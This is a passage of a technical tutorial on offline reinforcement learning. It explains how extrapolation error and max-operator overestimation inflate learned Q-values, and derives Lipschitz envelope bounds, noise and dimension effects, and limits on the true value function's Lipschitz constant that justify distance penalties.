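# Lipschitz bounds on extrapolation error in learned value functions, and distance penalties that correct it

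## Why learned values go wrong away from the data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Many of its methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward the program can expect from a given situation onward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital or vehicle fleet logs, and cannot try out actions while it learns. It must still estimate the value of actions missing from the record, and those estimates can be badly wrong. One way to account for this error is to assume that the true and learned values each change at a limited rate. The error at a new point then cannot exceed an amount that grows with the distance to the nearest recorded point, so subtracting a large enough multiple of that distance gives a cautious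 estimate.

### States, actions and values

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out the standard formalism in full in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent (the program that acts) is in a state $s$, which for a walking robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints. It takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of its size.

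The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\Big].$$

$Q^*$ is the same quantity when all later actions are optimal. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in each state. We often write the state and action as a single point, $x = (s,a)$.

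Both functions satisfy a recursion. For $Q^*$ it reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big],$$

and for $Q^\pi$ the action that $\pi$ takes in $s'$ replaces the maximum. The Bellman backup turns this equation into an update: put the current estimate on the right-hand side, compute the result, and make that the new estimate on the left. For a fixed policy, exact backups at every pair converge to the true $Q^\pi$ from any starting point, because each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. "At every pair" is the condition that offline learning cannot meet.

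An offline dataset $D$ is a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ produced by another policy, the behaviour policy. For each transition, a learning algorithm uses its current learned Q-function $\hat Q$ to compute the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, then adjusts the network to move $\hat Q(s,a)$ towards that target. When actions are continuous, the algorithm can't check every $a'$, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to find an action with a high estimated value.

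### How the error arises

The error enters through the training target. The state $s'$ is in the dataset because the recorded transition ended there, but the action $a'$ that maximises $\hat Q$ may not be. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) notes that training evaluates the Q-function at unseen actions but never at unseen states, which become a problem only when the finished policy acts in the world. When a state-action pair is missing from the dataset, the network's value for it is a by-product of fitting other pairs, and no target has ever corrected it.

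Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this failure extrapolation error. They traced it to missing data and to two other causes that can distort estimates even where data exist: a finite sample misrepresents the probabilities of outcomes in a random environment, and the training loss gives most weight to whatever the behaviour policy did most often. They explained that the error is much worse offline because the agent cannot test its estimates by acting. An agent that can act will try an action it overrates, receive less reward than it predicted and revise the estimate.

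Nothing so far makes the errors point upward. The maximum does that. Suppose that in the next state $s'$ there are three actions, left, stay and right, each with a true value of exactly 10. The dataset contains only stay, and the network has learned its value correctly. For left and right it guesses, and each guess is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, independently of the other. Every single estimate is then right on average. The four equally likely cases are:

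| Left (guess) | Stay (known) | Right (guess) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The maximum averages 10.75, although the true maximum is 10. In three cases out of four, an overestimate causes the backup to use an action that is not in the data.

The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with the first analysis. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are uniformly random over $[-1,1]$, the maximum is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is one half for three actions and about 0.82 for ten. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove a bound that does not assume random errors. If the errors of $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is $C > 0$,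 the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. Equal true values are the bad case, because when one action is better than the rest by more than the errors can offset, the maximum picks that action and adds no bias of its own.

Double Q-learning, a well-known remedy for this bias, uses one estimate to choose the action and a second to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the version most common in deep networks, as only a partial remedy. Offline learning adds a further difficulty, because a second network fitted to the same dataset also has no data at the missing pair.

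The backup then carries the error to pairs that the data do contain. Let the reward in the example be 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the true values are consistent ($1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$). The average target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10.75 = 10.675$, and training dutifully fits a recorded pair to it. If every next state has the same two gaps, and the guesses now scatter around the raised values, the next round adds to the excess, and the one after that adds more. The average estimate settles at 16.75 where the truth is 10. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the general recursion as

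$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the total error after round $k$ and $\delta_k$ the fresh error that the fit adds in that round. They expect $\delta_k$ to be high at unseen pairs, since training never minimises it there. Learning an estimate from other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping, hence their term "bootstrapping error".

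This problem proved surprisingly severe in practice when Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, then a standard actor-critic method, on three fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the most telling run, two agents learned simultaneously from the same experience, but only one chose the actions. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. Training on a million transitions from an expert did not help, because the learner soon chose actions the expert never took and its value estimates diverged. Even with a deliberately varied dataset of a million steps, collected with heavy random noise on the actions, the value estimates were highly unstable.

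More data, a common remedy for overfitting, does not always correct these errors. Kumar and colleagues trained a policy on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy earned negative returns while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. A larger sample of one expert's behaviour mostly adds points in regions the data already covers, which would explain the result.

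*SMAC* (2026) still calls value estimation errors the main obstacle that offline methods try to overcome. It adds that an inflated target reinforces the policy's preference for the actions whose values are inflated, which closes the feedback loop. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) likewise describes extrapolated values entering the backup and spreading from there.

### Between the data and beyond them

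In its narrower geometric sense, "extrapolation" means prediction outside the convex hull of the data. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, $x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, with weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction inside the hull is called interpolation. In offline reinforcement learning, "extrapolation error" covers both cases, since it concerns any state-action pair absent from the dataset.

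For small problems, the convex hull of the data is a fair guide to where learned values are accurate. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained deep Q-functions on a walk along a line, with positions from −10 to 10 and steps of at most 1. Their datasets left different parts of the state-action plane empty. Errors tended to be low inside the hull and just outside it.

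In high dimensions, the convex hull of the data is a poor guide to where predictions go wrong, because almost every new point lies outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of any realistic dataset. For points spread uniformly through a ball, they cite a limiting result in which the dataset needs more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ points before new ones land inside, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If this limit is applied directly to $d = 100$, that is some 11 trillion points. They also tested features from a pretrained image network. With 10 coordinates, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 coordinates only 1% did. Such networks classify new images well, so a prediction is not necessarily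 wrong just because the point is outside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He finds that most test samples do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But he agrees that hull membership is the wrong criterion, and reports that measures of closeness to the training data track accuracy better. Neither work is about value functions, but the point carries over. If the recorded points lie on a ring of radius 10, predicting at the centre counts as interpolation even though the nearest data is 10 units away, while predicting just outside the ring counts as extrapolation even though the nearest data may be only a tenth of a unit away. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that interpolation can go wrong in the gaps between samples. They fitted polynomials to exact values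 at sampled states and always included both end points, so every other state lay between samples. The maximum over ten such fits was still above the true value almost everywhere. The more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but was less accurate between them.

So the useful quantity is distance, and distance needs a metric: a rule $d$ that assigns every two points a number, which is zero only when they coincide, is the same in both directions, and never gets smaller by a detour. The usual choice is the straight-line distance,

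$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x_j - y_j)^2}.$$

The distance from a pair to the data is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the dataset:

$$d(x,D) = \min_{x_i \in D} d(x,x_i).$$

The last definition says how fast a function can change. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\, d(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x,y.$$

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is its greatest steepness. The sine has constant 1, while the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has none because it becomes infinitely steep at zero. A function with constant 5 can change by at most 1 over a distance of 0.2. The constant also depends on the metric, so measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres divides it by 100. The true Q-function has constant $L^*$ and the learned one has constant $\hat L$, and the two need not be equal.

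### What offline methods do about it

Most remedies belong to one of three families. The first constrains the policy so that the actions it supplies to the backup resemble those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with a generative model that proposes such actions.

The second approach lowers the values of unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that lowers Q-values for actions the learned policy favours and raises them for actions in the dataset. If that term has a large enough weight, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimate for an individual action may still be too high.

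The third family of methods never evaluates the Q-function at unseen actions during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which fits a value for each state by a regression that penalises underestimates of the recorded actions' values more than overestimates. The fitted value approaches that of the best action the data support, and the backup uses it in place of the maximum over actions.

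Caution has a drawback in all three. Li and colleagues deleted two small patches of data from a maze task, both on the route to the goal and close to recorded paths, and three leading methods of the time failed badly. An unseen action very close to a recorded one carries a different risk from an action at the far end of the range, but a rule that only separates seen from unseen actions treats them the same.

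A distance penalty makes the value estimate more cautious farther from the data $D$ by subtracting $\lambda\, d(x,D)$ from the learned value $\hat Q(x)$. To choose the weight $\lambda$ without relying on trial and error, we need to know how far $\hat Q(x)$ can be from the true value at a given distance from the data, and how much to subtract to guarantee that the estimate doesn't exceed the true value.

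## What a Lipschitz constant says about unseen points

Errors in value learning are hard to follow because the method builds its training targets from its own estimates. The role of distance is easier to see in an ordinary function $f$ with no recursion. Suppose we have measured $f$ exactly at $n$ points, with $f(x_i) = y_i$, and know that its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. These facts confine $f(x)$ to an interval at every other point $x$.

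### Floors and ceilings

Between a measured point $x_i$ and a new point $x$, the function can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x_i)$ and can rise by no more than that either. Each measurement therefore puts a floor and a ceiling on $f(x)$:

$$y_i - L\,d(x,x_i) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; y_i + L\,d(x,x_i).$$

All the floors hold at once, so only the highest one matters, and of the ceilings only the lowest:

$$\underline f(x) = \max_i\big(y_i - L\,d(x,x_i)\big), \qquad \overline f(x) = \min_i\big(y_i + L\,d(x,x_i)\big).$$

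These two functions are the lower and the upper envelope. Take three measurements on a line, $f(0)=1$, $f(1)=2$ and $f(3)=0$, with $L=2$:

| Measurement | Floor at $x=2$ | Ceiling at $x=2$ | Floor at $x=5$ | Ceiling at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(0)=1$ | −3 | 5 | −9 | 11 |
| $f(1)=2$ | 0 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| $f(3)=0$ | −2 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| Envelopes | 0 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

The value at 2 must lie in $[0,2]$, and the value at 5 in $[-4,4]$.

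A cleverer argument from the same data and the same $L$ cannot give a narrower interval, because each envelope is itself a function that $f$ could be. To see this for the lower envelope, take any two points $x$ and $x'$, and let $x_i$ be the measured point whose floor is highest at $x$. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is farther from $x_i$ than $x$ is by at most $d(x,x')$. Hence

$$\underline f(x') \;\ge\; y_i - L\,d(x',x_i) \;\ge\; \underline f(x) - L\,d(x,x').$$

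Swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the lower envelope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It also passes through the data: at a measured point $x_j$, the point's own floor is $y_j$, and no other floor is higher because two measured values never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the upper envelope.

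The true function may therefore be either envelope or any weighted average of the two, so every value between them is possible. The construction goes back to *Extension of range of functions* (McShane, 1934), which proves that a function with constant $L$ on part of a metric space extends to the whole space with the same constant. *Analytic extensions of differentiable functions defined in closed sets* (Whitney, 1934) gives the construction in a footnote. For finite data, *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau, 2026) also gives the width of the interval between the envelopes, which is at most $2L\,d(x,D)$. The proof doesn't depend on coordinates, so it holds for any metric on state-action pairs.

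### Between the points and beyond them

At $x=2$ the nearest measurement is 1 unit away. On its own it would leave an interval of width 4, yet the actual width is 2. The floor comes from $f(1)=2$ and the ceiling from $f(3)=0$. The function has to get from 2 down to 0 within two units, and a limit of 2 per unit leaves it little room for detours on the way. For two neighbouring measurements on a line, a distance $h$ apart and with values that differ by $\Delta$, the width between them is

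$$\min\big(2L\,d(x,D),\; Lh - \Delta\big).$$

In the example, $Lh-\Delta = 4-2 = 2$, which is the width everywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. If the two values had differed by 4, the most that $L$ allows, the width would be zero and $f$ would have to follow the straight line between them. Equal values constrain $f$ the least. In that case $Lh-\Delta = Lh$, and $2L\,d(x,D)$ never exceeds $Lh$, so data on both sides helps only by keeping every point in the gap within $h/2$ of a measurement.

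There are no measurements beyond $x=3$, so the one at $x=3$ alone sets the interval there. The other two are farther left, and their lower and upper bounds are never tighter, because the data already satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$. The interval therefore widens at the full rate of $2L$ per unit of distance, here 4. It is 8 wide at $x=5$ and 40 wide at $x=13$.

In several dimensions, being surrounded by data helps less than the picture on a line suggests. A floor from $x_i$ and a ceiling from $x_j$ leave a width of

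$$L\,\big(d(x,x_i)+d(x,x_j)\big) - (y_i-y_j),$$

which is small only if $x$ lies close to both points, or near a direct path between two points whose values differ by almost as much as $L$ permits. At the centre of the ring of radius 10 described earlier, the interval is $20L$ wide if all the measured values are equal, as wide as a single measurement 10 units away would leave it.

These bounds are guaranteed only if $L$ is at least the function's true Lipschitz constant. In the example, the data rule out $L=0.5$, because $f(0)=1$ would then limit the value at 1 to at most 1.5, and the measured value there is 2. The data are consistent with $L=1$, which gives the interval $[-2,2]$ at $x=5$, but if the true constant is 2, the true value there may be −4. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) treats this as a general limit on such checks, which can show that no function fits both the data and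 the assumed constant but can never confirm the assumption.

### The error of a fitted function

A neural network does not compute envelopes. Training produces some function $\hat f$ with a Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ of its own, which comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true value at every data point. To bound its error at a new point $x$, go through the nearest data point $x_i$:

$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)| \;\le\; |\hat f(x)-\hat f(x_i)| + |\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-f(x)|.$$

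The first term is how far the fitted function can move between the two points, at most $\hat L\,d(x,D)$. The middle term is at most $\varepsilon$, and the last, the movement of the true function, is at most $L\,d(x,D)$. Together,

$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)| \;\le\; (\hat L + L)\,d(x,D) + \varepsilon.$$

The bound includes the fitted function's Lipschitz constant because the true and fitted functions can move in opposite directions from the same data point. Suppose that in the example the true function falls at rate 2 after $x=3$, so that $f(5)=-4$, while a network that fits all three measurements exactly climbs at rate 3 and reaches $\hat f(5)=6$. The error is then $(3+2)\times 2=10$. Even if the true function changes slowly, the error can be large when the network is steep, and a training loss that only compares values at the data points doesn't directly limit the network's steepness elsewhere.

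If $L$ is correct, a network prediction of 6 must be wrong because it lies outside $[-4,4]$, and cutting it back to 4 reduces the largest possible error from 10 to 8. The midpoint of the interval is the safest guess, with an error of at most half the interval's width. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) study this midpoint as a predictor in *Lipschitz Interpolation*; control engineers use it for its worst-case guarantees. Their proof also involves a sum of two constants, the true Lipschitz constant and the one chosen for the envelopes. With exact data, the midpoint's error is at most half that sum times the distance to the data. The factor of one half arises because the errors of the upper and lower envelopes never have the same sign, so averaging the envelopes cancels part of the error.

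Reducing $\hat L$ can improve the guarantee far from the data, even if the function no longer fits the data exactly. A function that passes through all the data cannot have a constant below the steepest slope between two data points, which is 1 in the example, so its guaranteed error at distance $d$ is at best $3d$. The constant function $\hat f = 1$ has $\hat L = 0$ but misses two of the three measurements by 1, which gives a guarantee of $2d+1$. This is the better guarantee at distances greater than 1.

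The $\varepsilon$ in the bound is the largest error on the data, whereas training usually minimises an average. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 over 10,000 points is compatible with an error of 10 at one of them. When the errors $\varepsilon_i$ at individual points are known to differ, the same three steps work through any data point, and the best bound is

$$\min_i\big[(\hat L+L)\,d(x,x_i)+\varepsilon_i\big].$$

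The minimum may come from a point slightly farther away where the fit is more accurate.

### Noisy measurements

In a random environment, the same state and action can lead to different rewards and next states, so a value function's training targets scatter around the true values. Let $y_i = f(x_i)+e_i$, where the noise satisfies $|e_i| \le b$. Each floor then drops by $b$ and each ceiling rises by $b$. Huang and colleagues credit Milanese and Novara (2004) with showing that the widened envelopes are still the exact limits of all functions consistent with the data, $L$ and $b$. If $b=0.5$ in the example, the intervals become $[-0.5,2.5]$ at 2 and $[-4.5,4.5]$ at 5.

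Repeated measurements can shrink the added width. If the noise is at most $b=0.5$ in magnitude, readings of 1.5 and 2.3 at the same point place the true value in both $[1,2]$ and $[1.8,2.8]$, so it must lie in $[1.8,2]$. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite interval is certain to contain the true value.

Label noise can increase a fitted function's $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ measures the distance to the true values, not to the labels. A network with zero training loss has reproduced the noise, so its $\varepsilon$ can be as large as $b$. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, point out that the worst error of any function that fits every label exactly is at least the largest noise value in the sample. With Gaussian noise, that value grows without limit as the sample grows, and so does the worst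 error.

Label errors also enter the bound through $\hat L$. If two points a distance $h$ apart have labels that err by $b$ in opposite directions, an exact fit may need a slope of $L + 2b/h$ between them. With $L=2$, $b=0.5$ and $h=0.01$, that slope is 102, and the bound multiplies it by $d(x,D)$. Denser data make this problem worse because $h$ is smaller, even though they ought to help.

The remedies give up the exact fit. Sanjuan and colleagues replace the labels $y_i$ with adjusted values $z_i$ and choose these together with a constant $\ell$ by minimising

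$$\frac1n\sum_i \text{loss}(y_i-z_i) + \eta\,\ell \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |z_i-z_j|\le \ell\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

for selected pairs of points, where $\eta$ sets the price of steepness. The choice of loss turns out to matter. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, any positive $\eta$ makes the result less steep on those pairs than an exact fit, unless the exact fit is already flat. With the absolute difference as the loss, a small $\eta$ may change nothing at all, and the fit stays exact until $\eta$ passes a threshold set by the data.

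Hong and colleagues average neighbouring labels before taking the midpoint of the envelopes. For a function with constant 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, they average 100 labels at points within 0.05 of each reference point. The true values at those points differ from the value at the reference point by at most 0.05, and averaging 100 independent noise terms reduces the typical size of the noise tenfold. With high probability, the error is at most 0.1 times a factor that grows only with the square root of a logarithm of the number of reference points.

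### Functions too steep for a Lipschitz constant

Many continuous functions with no Lipschitz constant, such as the square root near zero, satisfy a weaker condition, Hölder continuity, which raises the distance to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le M\,d(x,y)^\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the Lipschitz condition with $L=M$. The square root satisfies it with $M=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$. The envelopes carry over with $M\,d(x,x_i)^\alpha$ in place of $L\,d(x,x_i)$, because a metric raised to such a power is still a metric. (Since $(u+v)^\alpha \le u^\alpha+v^\alpha$, a detour still never shortens the way.) Huang and colleagues state their convergence results for distances of this kind. If the fitted function is Lipschitz and the true one only Hölder, the same three steps give

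$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)| \;\le\; \hat L\,d(x,D) + M\,d(x,D)^\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

A Hölder condition weakens the guarantee most near the data, where the Lipschitz bound is tightest. With $M=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the true function can change by 0.1 over a distance of 0.01, ten times as much as a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow, and halving that possible change requires data four times as close. Far from the data, the Hölder term grows more slowly than a Lipschitz term. A function that jumps satisfies neither condition at the jump, and whether a true value function satisfies either depends on the environment and the policy.

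### The cost of dimension

All these bounds become useful when $d(x,D)$ is small. A guarantee over the whole space depends on the covering radius, the largest distance from any point of the space to its nearest data point. The covering number is the smallest number of points needed to bring the covering radius down to a given size.

The number of data points needed to cover a cube with sides of length 1 is easiest to count using the largest-coordinate distance, $\max_j |x_j-y_j|$. Each data point then covers a cube of side 0.2, which contains everything within 0.1 of it in every coordinate. Five of these fit along each edge, so covering a cube with $p$ coordinates takes $5^p$ points, or 25 in the plane. HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates, so it would take $5^{23}$ points, about $1.2\times10^{16}$. Straight-line distance is never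 smaller than the largest-coordinate distance, so covering the cube in straight-line distance takes at least as many points.

Datasets of a million transitions are common in this field. Even if a million points are placed as well as possible in the 23-dimensional cube, some point of the cube is at least 0.27 from the nearest one. With a single point at the centre, the largest such distance is 0.5. Halving this covering radius takes about $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million, times as much data. The problem also extends beyond a few remote corners, since at most 0.07% of the cube's volume lies within 0.2 of the million points.

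No method can guarantee a worst-case error below $L$ times the covering radius without assuming more about $f$ than its Lipschitz constant. Suppose that every measurement is zero. The functions $L\,d(x,D)$ and $-L\,d(x,D)$ both have Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and vanish at every data point, so both fit the data exactly. Any prediction at the point farthest from the data is therefore wrong by at least $L$ times the covering radius for one of the two functions.

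Noise adds comparatively little to the amount of data needed. With $n$ exact measurements spread well over the cube, the worst error shrinks like $n^{-1/p}$. Huang and colleagues prove a rate with exponent $1/(p+1)$ for uniform noise, up to a logarithmic factor, and cite the classical rate for Gaussian noise, which has exponent $1/(p+2)$. The difference matters in the plane, where halving the error takes four times the data without noise and roughly eight times with uniform noise. At 23 coordinates the exponents are 1/23, 1/24 and 1/25, all too small to be practical. A Hölder power of one half increases the data needed far more than noise does, since halving the error then takes $2^{46}$ times the data even without noise.

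The usual reply is that real data do not fill the cube. A running robot repeats a gait, so its joint angles and speeds vary together, and most combinations of the 23 numbers never occur. If the recorded pairs lie near a five-dimensional set of unit size, about 3,000 well-placed points cover it to within 0.1. Hong and colleagues account for this with the doubling dimension, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls needed to cover any ball in the set. A straight line needs two such balls, so its dimension is 1 no matter how many coordinates the surrounding space has. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses upper and lower envelopes to bound a policy's expected reward, and there too the covering radius shrinks at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension.

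Low intrinsic dimension improves predictions near the set on which the data lie, but not away from it. If all the data lie on a line in the plane, a point 0.3 from that line stays at least 0.3 from the data, however many measurements there are. The same problem arises in offline learning when the backup uses unseen actions. If the data come from a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, every other action in that state lies off the set.

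Even if the states lie in a three-dimensional set, covering all six action coordinates as well raises the dimension to nine. Covering to within 0.1 then takes $5^9$ points, about two million. A large dataset could provide this coverage if the policy that collected it tried actions across their whole range. Tang and colleagues' rate depends on a similar condition, that the data distribution covers the state-action pairs visited by the policy under evaluation.

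## When the true value function is Lipschitz

A designer can lower only one of the two Lipschitz constants in the error bound, $\hat L$, by using a different network or penalizing steep slopes during training. The rewards, the environment's transitions, the discount factor and the metric determine the other constant, $L^*$, so changing the network does not affect it. $L^*$ is modest in some environments and in the thousands in others, and in many it does not exist.

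### From rewards and transitions to values

In a deterministic environment, taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $T(s,a)$ and earns reward $r(s,a)$. We define the distance between two state-action pairs as the distance between their states plus the distance between their actions. If the reward function has Lipschitz constant $L_r$ and the transition function has Lipschitz constant $L_T$, then two pairs a distance $h$ apart earn rewards that differ by at most $L_r h$ and lead to next states at most $L_T h$ apart.

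Now run Bellman backups from $Q_0 = 0$, and let $L_k$ be the constant of $Q_k$. The value of a state, $V_k(s)=\max_a Q_k(s,a)$, changes no faster than $Q_k$ does. Whatever action is best in one state is also available in a nearby one, where it is worth at most $L_k$ times the distance less. The next backup is $Q_{k+1}(x) = r(x)+\gamma V_k(T(x))$, so for any two pairs $x$ and $y$

$$|Q_{k+1}(x)-Q_{k+1}(y)| \;\le\; L_r\,d(x,y) + \gamma L_k\,d(T(x),T(y)) \;\le\; (L_r+\gamma L_T L_k)\,d(x,y).$$

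This gives the recursion $L_{k+1} = L_r + \gamma L_T L_k$. From $L_0=0$ it produces $L_r$, then $L_r(1+\gamma L_T)$, then $L_r(1+\gamma L_T+\gamma^2L_T^2)$, a geometric series whose sum is finite only if $\gamma L_T<1$. The backups converge to $Q^*$, and a limit of functions that all respect a given rate of change respects it too. Hence

$$L^* \;\le\; \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_T} \qquad\text{if } \gamma L_T<1.$$

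The $k$-th term of the series corresponds to the reward $k$ steps ahead. A small difference between two states can grow by a factor of $L_T^k$ in that time, while discounting multiplies its weight by $\gamma^k$. The condition $\gamma L_T<1$ means that the weight shrinks faster than the difference can grow.

Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same formula for costs, with constants that compare different states under the same action. Those state constants are the only ones that have to satisfy the condition, because the current action affects the future only through the next state. If a unit change of action changes the reward by at most $L_{r,a}$ and moves the next state by at most $L_{T,a}$, then $Q^*$ changes by at most

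$$L_{r,a} + \gamma L_{T,a}\,L_V$$

per unit of action, where $L_V$ is the constant of the state values. Take a point that moves by a tenth of the chosen action, $s'=s+0.1a$, with a reward that depends only on the state and has constant 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the state values have a constant of up to 100, but $Q^*$ changes by at most $0.99\times0.1\times100=9.9$ per unit of action. For an unseen action in a recorded state, the usual case during offline training, the smaller number applies.

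### Random transitions and fixed policies

In a random environment, a state-action pair leads to a distribution of next states, so the condition needs a distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose one pair leads to states 0 and 10 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and a second pair leads to them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.1 of the probability a distance of 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

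A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so its averages under two distributions differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between them. If the next-state distributions from any two state-action pairs a distance $h$ apart are within Wasserstein distance $L_P h$ of each other, the derivation still holds with $L_P$ in place of $L_T$, and Zhu and Yu obtain $L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$. Adding noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the state or action, $s'=T(s,a)+\text{noise}$, doesn't worsen the bound, because matching equal noise values in the two distributions shows that $L_P$ is at most $L_T$.

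The formula changes for $Q^\pi$, the value of a fixed policy. The next action is now $\pi(s')$, so a shift in the next state also shifts the action taken there. If the policy has constant $L_\pi$, two next states a distance $h$ apart give next pairs up to $(1+L_\pi)h$ apart, and the recursion leads to

$$L_{Q^\pi} \;\le\; \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)} \qquad\text{if } \gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)<1.$$

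With straight-line distance on state-action pairs, $\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2}$ replaces $1+L_\pi$. The condition is stricter than the one for $Q^*$ because the maxima at two neighbouring states can be compared using the same action, while a policy may choose different actions there. A policy that switches abruptly, say from steering left to steering right, has no finite $L_\pi$, and its value can jump at the switch even in a smooth environment.

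Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse the same build-up through gradients and call it "compounding variations". But their closed formula gives too small a Lipschitz constant, because the proof bounds the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. If the state $s$ never changes and the reward is $\delta s$, every future reward has slope $\delta$, so the value has slope $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this slope is $10\delta$, but their formula gives about $2.3\delta$. A distance penalty based on their formula could therefore be less than a quarter of the required size.

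### How large the constant gets

The table gives the bound on $L^*$ as a multiple of $L_r$.

| $L_T$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.05 | 18 | no bound | no bound |

At $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, the condition requires $L_T$ below about 1.01. Even a vehicle that simply moves by its chosen displacement, $s'=s+a$, has $L_T=1$, which gives a bound of $100\,L_r$ on the value function's Lipschitz constant.

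The bound is less loose than that factor of 100 suggests, because the same factor limits how much any two values can differ. If all rewards lie in a range of width $R$, that difference is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. With $L_T=1$, the Lipschitz bound is tighter than this trivial limit at every distance below $R/L_r$. For a reward that rises steadily from 0 to 1 across one unit of space, this distance is one unit, and it shrinks to a tenth of a unit if the same rise happens within a tenth of a unit.

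Unstable physical systems fail the condition. A weight balanced on top of a light one-metre rod falls away from upright at an exponential rate of about 3.1 per second, so at 20 decisions per second the gap between two slightly different angles grows by a factor of about 1.17 per step. Shorter time steps bring this factor closer to 1, but $\gamma$ must also be closer to 1 for the agent to plan over the same number of seconds.

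### When nearby states separate too fast

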